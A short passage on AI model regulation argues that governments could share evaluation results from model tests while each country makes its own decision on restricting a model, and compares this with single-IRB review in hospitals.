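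A government could also rely on another country's tests without accepting that country's decision. The European Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model but must still decide whether to restrict it. Unlike hospitals under single-IRB review, governments could share test results and each make their own approval decision, since two countries may agree on what a model can do but disagree about how much risk to accept.
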